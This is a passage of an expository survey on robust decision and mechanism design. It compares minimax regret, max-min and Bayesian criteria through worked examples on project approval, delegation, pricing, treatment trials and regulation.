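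The director does better still if the manager can propose several projects. When m is 0, the optimal rule approves a project proposed alone for certain if its value to the company, v, is at least 0.75, and otherwise with probability 0.25/(1 − v). The offices again have an even chance of approval. If the manager also has a heating upgrade worth 0.2 to him and 1 to the company, he will propose both only if he expects at least the 0.5 he could get from proposing the offices alone. The director can give him that by approving the offices with probability 0.375 and the upgrade with probability 0.625. The company then gets 0.81 on average, and the regret is 0.19. If he could propose only one project, he would propose the offices and the regret would be 0.5.

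When the manager can propose several projects and m is 0, the minimax regret is 0.25. Suppose that when he proposes only a project worth 1 to him and v to the company, the director approves it with probability p. If it is his only project, her regret is (1 − p)v. If he also has a project worth nothing to him and 1 to the company, she must still choose the first with probability at least p, because he could propose it alone, so her regret is at least p(1 − v). She minimises the larger of these two amounts by setting p = v, which makes both v(1 − v). This is largest at v = 1/2, where it is 0.25.

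As m rises, the manager has less reason to hide projects, and the minimax regret falls whether he can propose one project or several. When m is 0.5, the minimax regret is 0.33 with one proposal and 0.17 with several. The manager needs to propose only two projects to reach the lower regret, the one that would give him the most if he proposed it alone and the one that is best for the company.

The director has to keep promises that she will later want to break. She must sometimes reject every project, or choose a worse one when a better one has been proposed. If she can commit to rejecting every project but not to choosing a worse one, she does no better with several proposals than with one.

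Guo and Shmaya find a similar pattern in a 1986 survey of how twelve large manufacturers chose projects. In the survey's example, an employee who could propose only one of several ways to save energy chose a small project, because larger ones needed enthusiastic support that cost-cutting rarely attracted. The company's approval process made large, low-priority projects less likely to succeed, which discourages managers from proposing them, even though the company did not draw lots.

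Armstrong and Vickers solved a Bayesian version in 2010 in which the manager proposes one project and the director does not randomise. The director approves the project if its value to the company exceeds a threshold that varies with its value to the manager. To set this threshold, she needs to know the distributions of the number of projects and of their payoffs. Under the regret rule, the threshold does not depend on the manager's payoff, and the director needs to know only the range of possible payoffs.

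A Bayesian director can do very well if her information is right. If she is almost certain that exactly three projects are available, she can promise to choose the best of three and to reject any shorter list. The manager then reveals all three, and she loses almost nothing. But if only two projects are available, she has to reject the list and gets nothing.

### Delegating a decision without payments

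Sometimes the director cannot judge a proposal and can only limit what the manager may choose. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a decision such as how much to invest in a new market. The best amount for the company is a state θ between 0 and 1 that only the manager observes. The manager wants θ + b, where b is a bias between 0 and 1 that the director knows. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal, and the director cannot use payments.

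An informed planner would choose θ and lose nothing in any state. The director's regret therefore equals her loss, so minimax regret and max-min select the same rule. Max-min is informative here because no state makes every decision equally good or bad.

Without randomisation, the director should give the manager full discretion if b is at most 1/2 and none if it is higher. If she leaves him any real choice, there is some state in which he takes his preferred decision or one even further from hers, and her regret is at least b². If she instead fixes the decision at 1/2, her largest regret is 1/4.

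A lottery over the limits does better. Suppose b = 1/2 and the director fixes the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the manager choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed decision works well in low states, and discretion works well in high ones. Her largest regret falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

Randomness also takes the place of payments. With payments, a designer can charge the agent for an option he would otherwise always claim. Here the director makes higher decisions riskier, which the manager dislikes because his loss is quadratic. If the average decision rises with the state but stays below his ideal, the decision's variance must rise too, or he would overstate the state. The variance also hurts the director, so she has to weigh the benefit of using his information against the added risk. The table shows the optimal balance when b is 1/2.

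| State | Manager's ideal | Average decision | Variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.104 | 0.166 |

The director can achieve this by always allowing a default of 0.41, never allowing anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and sometimes allowing a range above 0.59, with random lower and upper limits. In the lowest state, the manager wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.41 and 0.59, so the gap keeps him at the default.

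She can also run the rule in stages. She announces the lower limit of the higher range, and the manager either accepts the default or applies for more. If he applies, a lottery decides whether he gets the higher range. According to He and colleagues, this resembles companies' stage-gate reviews, in which a project must clear a hurdle before it can receive a much larger budget.

The proof that no rule does better uses a worst-case distribution of states. When b = 1/2, the state is 0 with probability 0.18 and 1 with probability 0.30, and otherwise lies between 0 and 0.5, with lower values more likely. For any t in that range, the states above t average t + 0.5, which is what the manager wants in state t, so the director gains nothing by raising or lowering his limit slightly.

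Under the worst-case distribution, the average state is 0.41. If the director fixed the decision there, her average regret would be 0.166, and no rule that uses the manager's information achieves less.

In the Bayesian version, the director knows the distribution of states. Under a regularity condition, her best rule is to let the manager choose any decision within an interval, with no gaps or lotteries. If all states are equally likely and b is 0.25, she should let him choose any decision up to 0.75. If b is 0.5, she should fix the decision at 0.5. The table compares these rules with the regret-minimising ones.

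| Bias | Rule | Largest regret | Average regret, all states equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Cap of 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | Regret-minimising lottery | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | Fixed decision of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | Regret-minimising lottery | 0.166 | 0.146 |

With the smaller bias, the lottery reduces the largest regret by about 5 per cent but raises average regret by more than a third, so a director with even a rough idea of the distribution would probably prefer the cap. With the larger bias, the lottery reduces the largest regret by a third but raises average regret by three quarters.

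The director needs less information to use the lottery, only the range of states and an upper limit on the bias. This is because the rule designed for the largest possible bias remains optimal when the bias may be anywhere between zero and that limit. Knowing a little more can change the form of the rule. He and colleagues cite studies in which the director also knows the average state, and the best rule is again an interval or a lottery over intervals.

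## Judging the choice of criterion

A proof that a design has the highest guarantee or the smallest maximum regret shows that the design is optimal under the chosen criterion, but not that the criterion was the right one to choose. Critics have raised objections to each criterion since the 1950s, and a designer can use most of these objections to check a finished result.

### Scoring a design on the other criteria

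One way to check the choice of criterion is to evaluate the resulting design on other criteria. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, did this for a seller with one good and one buyer whose value has a known upper limit. They measured regret and the ratio against the revenue the seller could earn if the distribution of the buyer's value were known.

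A pricing rule's score on each criterion compares its result with the best that any rule can achieve. The max-min score is the rule's guaranteed revenue divided by the highest possible guarantee, and the ratio score is calculated the same way. The regret score is the lowest maximum regret that any rule can achieve divided by the rule's own maximum regret, so a score of 50 per cent means that the rule's maximum regret is twice as large as necessary. A rule's overall score is the lowest of the three. The table gives each rule's lowest overall score across values of the known mean, median or lower limit.

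| What the seller knows besides the upper limit | Max-min rule | Regret rule | Ratio rule | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| Mean and variance | 51% | 49% | 71% | 86% |
| Median | 34% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Lower limit | 33% | 0% | 31% | 58% |

The zeros come from buyers with low values. A seller who minimises regret may never serve them, and then her guarantee and her ratio are both zero. If she knows the mean, the buyer's value cannot always be low, and the regret rule's score rises to 44 per cent. The score also rises when the range of values is narrow. If values lie between a and 1, with a above 0.37, the regret rule secures a fraction 1 − ln(1/a) of the highest guarantee, which is 31 per cent when a is 0.5 and 89 per cent when a is 0.9.

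To find the compromise, Anunrojwong and colleagues first solve the three problems separately. They then pick a trial score c and check whether a single random price can reach it on all three criteria. When there are finitely many possible values, they can check this with a linear programme. They raise c if such a price exists and lower it otherwise, until they find the highest score that works.

When the buyer's value is between 1 and 100, the seller's best attainable results are a guarantee of 1, a largest regret of 36.8 and a ratio of 0.178. To score c on all three, her expected revenue from a buyer with value v must be at least c, at least 0.178cv and at least v − 36.8/c. Raising expected revenue at value v by a small amount takes 1/v times that amount of probability. The probability needed across all values adds up to 1 when c is about 0.52. She then charges 1 with probability 0.52, a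 price between 5.6 and 79 with probability 0.24, and a higher price the rest of the time.

| Rule | Guaranteed revenue | Largest regret | Smallest share of benchmark | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1 | 99 | 1% | 6% |
| Regret | 0 | 36.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.18 | 82 | 18% | 18% |
| Compromise | 0.52 | 71 | 9% | 52% |

Anunrojwong and colleagues conclude that decision makers need not compromise among criteria. That is too strong for this seller, whose largest regret under the compromise is almost twice the lowest achievable. The compromise suits a designer who cannot defend one criterion over the others, but a designer who can gives up a lot by hedging. More knowledge does not always reduce this loss. When the seller knows the variance as well as the mean, the compromise's score falls from 92 to 86 per cent, because the rules it is compared with also improve.

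All these scores are worst cases. To compare average performance, Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, which is the max-min rule for costs, gave an average cost of 0.343. In this small problem, minimising regret gave 0.329, nearly as good as the 0.325 for a planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely. Picking at random would have given 0.5.

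### Options that nobody chooses

A designer who uses minimax regret may choose design a over design b, but switch to b after learning of a third design, c, that she does not choose.

| Design | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, a and b only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| c | 10 | 0 | | 7 |

She picks b when only a and b are available, but switches to a when c is added, because c raises the benchmark in state 1 from 6 to 10 and leaves b 7 short. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a requirement known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

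Manski replies that breaking the requirement matters only if it makes the decision maker worse off. A unique regret-minimising choice is never dominated, and when several choices tie, at least one of them is generally undominated. He also cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that axioms of this kind cannot justify a decision rule without regard to its context.

The reply holds in the example as long as the designer cannot use lotteries. If she can, tossing a coin between b and c pays 6.5 in state 1 and 3.5 in state 2, more than a in both states. Minimax regret then selects the coin toss and so avoids the dominated design. But the choice depends on the menu even with lotteries. With only a and b available, the lottery that minimizes maximum regret chooses a with probability 3/7. Adding a version of c that pays 7 and 0 raises this probability to 4/7, although the lottery never uses c.

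How much this matters depends on who controls the menu. A seller who minimises regret over all possible mechanisms has a menu fixed by the incentive and participation constraints, and nobody can add to it. A public planner who compares bids is more exposed. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the regret-minimising choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. Suppose a planner must choose a power station, and costs depend on the price of gas:

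| Bid | Cost if gas is expensive | Cost if gas is cheap | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Y | 24 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Z | 9 | 21 | | 16 |

X is clearly the better of the first two bids. Once Z arrives, the planner chooses Y, which costs four times as much as X if gas is cheap and saves almost nothing if gas is expensive. The firm behind Y would gain from getting someone to submit Z.

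Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median cost in each scenario instead of the lowest, since one extreme bid moves a median less. This needs a fair number of honest bids. With only these three, the median rule also switches from X to Y. Anderson and Zachary also prove that no rule based on regrets can avoid the problem entirely unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner can at least remove each rejected bid in turn and recalculate. If the winner changes, she should check that the rejected bid was a genuine offer.

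Pairwise comparisons create a related problem. Suppose that in three states design x gives payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, design y gives 2, 3 and 1, and design z gives 3, 1 and 2. When the designs are compared two at a time, x has lower maximum regret than y, y has lower than z, and z has lower than x. A committee that compares two designs and then sets the winner against the third therefore always chooses the design it considers last. Comparing all three together avoids this, and the designs tie.

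The choice of states needs the same scrutiny as the choice of options. When a planner sets a single quantity and regret has one low point in each scenario, two scenarios determine the answer. In 2015, Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a later winter. It considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the recommendation, provided they stayed between those two. In 2021, a government panel of experts was still worried about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Max-min also depends on the extremes, so a planner who avoids probabilities must instead defend a judgement about which scenarios are too extreme to include.

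### What each criterion gives up

An axiom is a requirement on choices that seems reasonable by itself, and theorists use sets of axioms to find out what a criterion commits its user to. Stoye (2011) derives the Bayesian rule, max-min, minimax regret and other criteria from such sets, and identifies von Neumann–Morgenstern independence as the axiom that selects regret over max-min. Under independence, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third.

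Max-min violates this axiom. Suppose design d pays 1 in both states and design e pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Max-min selects d. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the designer's choice takes effect or her predecessor's design stays in place, and the predecessor's design pays 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Choosing d now pays on average 5.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, while choosing e pays 5 in both. Max-min therefore selects e, even though the coin toss has nothing to do with the merits of d and e.

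Regret selects e in both cases. In each state, the predecessor's design adds the same amount to both options, and therefore to the benchmark, so the only change in the gaps between them is that they shrink by half. A designer whose payoff also depends on things she does not control, such as other departments' projects or the general state of the market, has a reason to prefer regret here.

In return, minimax regret gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only partly. Anderson and Zachary summarise eight axioms, also from Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. One says that if in every state some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is chosen. In the example with a, b and c, the third design changed the choice only because it was best in state 1. If it had paid 5 there, the designer would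 have kept b. An intruder therefore has to offer something that would be best in some state, which makes submitting a fake bid riskier.

A Bayesian designer satisfies both independence and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but needs a prior. Choosing between max-min and regret therefore partly means choosing which of these two axioms to violate.

### Changing one's mind after seeing the data

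A designer who chooses a rule by minimax regret may no longer want to follow it after seeing the data, as Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. Their main example is a trial in which a fair coin assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. Stoye proved in 2009 that the regret-minimising rule in effect gives the new treatment a point for each success with it and each failure with the old one, gives the old treatment a point for each other outcome, and chooses the treatment with more points.

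Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on the new one. The rule gives each treatment a point for every patient who recovers on it and for every patient who does not recover on the other. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points and the old one gets 550 + 1 = 551, so the rule selects the old treatment, although its success rate is 55 per cent and the new one's is 99 per cent.

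The points system makes sense before the trial because in one worst case for the planner the two success rates sum to 100 per cent, so a failure with one treatment counts as much in favour of the other as a success with the other. Lim and Park prove that every worst-case distribution puts all its weight on states where the two rates differ by one fixed amount, about 2.3 percentage points for 1,100 patients. After the trial, only someone who still believed in a gap of that size could defend choosing the old treatment, but the observed gap is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

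A fair coin would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, since 100 is about 27 standard deviations below the expected 550. But milder cases occur in practice. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told a random half of 500 men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. Providing the information gets 22 points and withholding it gets 24, so the choice under the regret rule is to withhold it.

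The rule did this in 18 subgroups where a one-sided test favoured providing the information at the 10 per cent level, and in two of those the test also favoured it at the 5 per cent level. The subgroups overlap and come from a search through many combinations of characteristics, so they show that such conflicts happen but are weak evidence of how often. The conflicts arise because the groups differ in size. When most people do not sign up whether or not they get the information, the larger group has more failures, and the rule counts them against whatever that group received. With groups of equal size, the rule picks the option with the higher success rate.

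Lim and Park propose a different order of moves. In the usual game Nature picks the state before the data arrive, and in theirs it picks after seeing them. The designer needs a probability μ(z) for each possible set of data z, and a set Q(z) of beliefs that she would still consider possible after seeing z. She then minimises

Σ_z μ(z) × (largest expected regret, over the beliefs in Q(z), of what she does after z)

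The plan that is best in advance is also best after every result, because each set of data has its own term in the sum. If the planner can choose any plan, the probabilities μ(z) do not affect which is best. Q(z) could, for example, contain all beliefs confined to a 95 per cent confidence interval. In the two-treatment trial, the planner would then choose whichever treatment did better, and she would provide the information in all 18 subgroups.

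Three axioms characterise the max-min version. The designer must be an ordinary Bayesian about bets on the data alone. When two plans differ only after one result, her ranking of them must not depend on what they prescribe after other results. After any result, she must judge her options by the worst case over some set of beliefs. The regret version combines similar requirements with most of Stoye's axioms. Consistency improves, but the theory does not determine how wide the confidence interval should be, and the designer is no longer assured that her plan minimised maximum regret, as judged before the data came in.

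This objection is weaker for a mechanism than for a trial. A seller has to commit to her rules anyway, because buyers would bid differently if they thought she might change the rules after seeing their bids. Wanting to deviate afterwards is a drawback of commitment that Bayesian designers face too. The objection does apply to data that arrive before the mechanism starts, such as results from a pilot sale. A designer who plans to use such data can take the worst-case distribution from her optimality proof, update it on the data, and check whether anyone could reasonably hold the resulting beliefs.

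### Evidence that changes nothing

Savage and Manski objected to max-min because it can lead a decision maker to ignore any amount of evidence. In 1992 Giovanni Parmigiani raised a similar objection to regret, showing that a regret minimiser would pay nothing for some relevant experiments.

For example, the seller whose buyer has a value between 0 and 100 has a largest regret of 36.8. Suppose a test would tell her whether the value is below 30. If it is, she can lower her prices and keep her regret to about 11. If it is not, her largest regret is still 36.8. The test does not reduce her largest regret overall, so she would pay nothing for it. A Bayesian who thinks all values equally likely would pay up to 2.25, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the test would let her charge 15 and earn 7.5 on average from a buyer she would otherwise have lost.

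Sadler answers that regret is much less vulnerable than max-min, because one can always devise an experiment that a regret minimiser would pay for. An experiment that revealed the state would remove all her regret, so she would pay up to her full minimax regret, which is 36.8 for this seller. Sadler adds that a Bayesian also declines to pay for some relevant experiments. One example is a trial too small to change her mind.

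A planner who minimises regret can nevertheless ignore much of her data. Lim and Park describe a planner who has two studies of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in her own population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. The regret-minimising rule uses only the second study. If the first study finds an effect of 5 and the second an effect of −0.05, she rejects the policy, although the lower end of the first study's 95 per cent interval is still about 1 after she subtracts the largest possible difference of 2. Manski mentions a more extreme case, also from Stoye. If patients differ in a continuous characteristic such as weight, and the planner puts no limit on how the treatment effect varies with it, she ignores the trial altogether, because no trial patient has exactly the same weight as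 a future one. She can avoid this by assuming that patients of similar weight respond similarly.

Whoever supplies the evidence can also exploit a worst-case criterion. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a researcher who reports true but incomplete statistics to a policymaker who uses max-min. The researcher can steer the policymaker to any action, whatever the truth, exactly when every action has the same worst-case payoff. Max-min cannot rank the actions in that case, and Rosenthal proves that the researcher then needs to hide only a single dimension of the data.

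In Rosenthal's example, the full data show that 25 per cent of people would do well untreated and 12.5 per cent would do well if treated. The researcher reports everything except the success rate in one group of untreated people. The policymaker still knows that treatment succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time, but the success rate without it could now be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. Max-min therefore selects treatment. A policymaker who minimised regret would correctly decide not to treat, because treating could lower the success rate by as much as 37.5 points and not treating could lower it by at most 12.5.

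A researcher who controls which data are disclosed can also exploit the regret criterion. If the researcher reveals nothing and the policymaker does not randomise, all treatments have the same maximum regret, and the researcher gets their preferred one if ties are broken in their favour. Randomising removes the tie, because an even lottery over the treatments has a lower maximum regret than any single treatment. A designer who relies on someone else's data should therefore ask which undisclosed figures could reverse her choice.

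### Whether the designer can use a lottery

Many of the regret results depend on randomising. If a seller knows only that the buyer's value is at most 100, randomising her price can cut her largest possible regret from 50 to 36.8, but only if she can carry out the draw and Nature cannot react to it.

The figure of 36.8 is an average over the prices the seller might draw. If she draws 95 and the buyer would have paid 94, she makes no sale and her regret is 94. A manager whose superiors will judge her on one sale may reasonably prefer a fixed price of 50, which keeps her regret to at most 50. The average matters more to a firm with many separate sales.

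The seller may also be tempted to draw a price again. If she privately expects the buyer to pay about 60, a draw of 95 will look like a mistake to her, and she may be able to discard it unnoticed. Drawing the price in public, or having a third party draw it, would solve this.

The benefit of randomizing disappears if Nature chooses the buyer's value after the price is drawn. That cannot happen when the value is already settled, but buyers can produce the same effect by waiting. If they can return until the price is low, everyone who buys pays about 36.8, and the seller's regret is 63.2 when the value is 100. She would have done better with a fixed price of 50. The season-long price plan from Eren and Maglaras has the same weakness because it starts high and ends low, so a patient customer pays only the lowest price. Charging different prices in separate places works better if customers cannot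 easily travel between them.

Rosenthal observes that real policymakers do not usually randomise over policies. Theorists often exclude lotteries as well. Carroll's result on linear contracts, for example, assumes a deterministic contract, although the employer could typically get a higher guarantee with a random one. A designer who cannot randomise should solve the problem again without lotteries and report the resulting guarantee or regret. The change can be large, as in the delegation problem with a bias of 0.5, where minimax regret rises from 0.166 to 0.25. In other problems the design may not change. An online platform, for instance, does as well with one cutoff as with a lottery over cutoffs.

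### When max-min is the right choice

The most common argument for max-min is the risk of ruin. Suppose a firm has reserves of 10 and must choose between two designs. Design A loses 12 in the bad state and earns 100 in the good one, while design B earns 1 in the bad state and 60 in the good one. The largest regret is 13 for A and 40 for B, so minimax regret selects A, which may bankrupt the firm, whereas max-min selects B.

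Before switching criteria, the firm should check that its payoffs include everything it would lose. If bankruptcy also destroys future business worth 50, A's payoff in the bad state is −62, its largest regret is 63, and the regret criterion also selects B. Max-min is needed only when the firm cannot put a number on the loss from bankruptcy, or when no gain would make up for that loss.

A duty to maintain some minimum is a clearer case. A pension scheme that has promised a minimum payment, or a utility with a legal duty to supply, fails if it falls below that minimum, however well it does otherwise. The designer can still treat the minimum as a constraint and minimise regret among the designs that meet it.

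Suppose the seller whose buyer has a value between 1 and 100 must earn at least f on average whatever the buyer's value, where f is at most 1. She minimizes her largest regret by charging 1 with probability f and spreading the remaining probability over prices p between 100e^(−(1−f)) and 100 with density 1/p. Her largest regret is then 100e^(−(1−f)) − f.

| Required floor | Largest regret |
|---|---|
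| 0 | 36.8 |
| 0.1 | 40.6 |
| 0.5 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 99 |

A small floor adds little to the designer's largest regret, but raising the floor from 0.5 to 1 adds almost 39. A designer considering max-min should find out whether her duty requires the highest possible guarantee or only an adequate one.

Max-min is also sensible when the worst case is likely. This seller would charge 1 even as a Bayesian if, for every price p, the chance that the buyer would pay p or more were at most 1/p. That means, for instance, at most a 10 per cent chance that he would pay 10 or more, and at most 2 per cent that he would pay 50 or more. She can judge whether this is plausible without a full prior.

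Cass Sunstein's article *Maximin* argues that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea in public regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. According to Sunstein, the rule is attractive when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable, when they are improbable but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost on average, when regulators cannot assign probabilities, or when the distribution has a fat tail, so that extreme outcomes are more probable than usual.

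Under the first two conditions, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend preventing the worst case, so max-min is at most a shortcut to the same answer. It changes the decision mainly when regulators have no probabilities or face fat tails. Sunstein sees difficulties in those cases too, because removing a danger may impose very high costs or eliminate very large gains. A new technology may have an unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which *Maximin* calls a "miracle", and a regulator who looks only at the worst case gives that benefit no weight.

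Minimax regret gives weight to a possible miracle, since forgoing one causes large regret. The regulator must then specify how large a miracle she considers possible. If she includes an enormous one, it will dominate her decision just as an enormous catastrophe does under max-min, so she should test whether her decision changes under a more modest figure.
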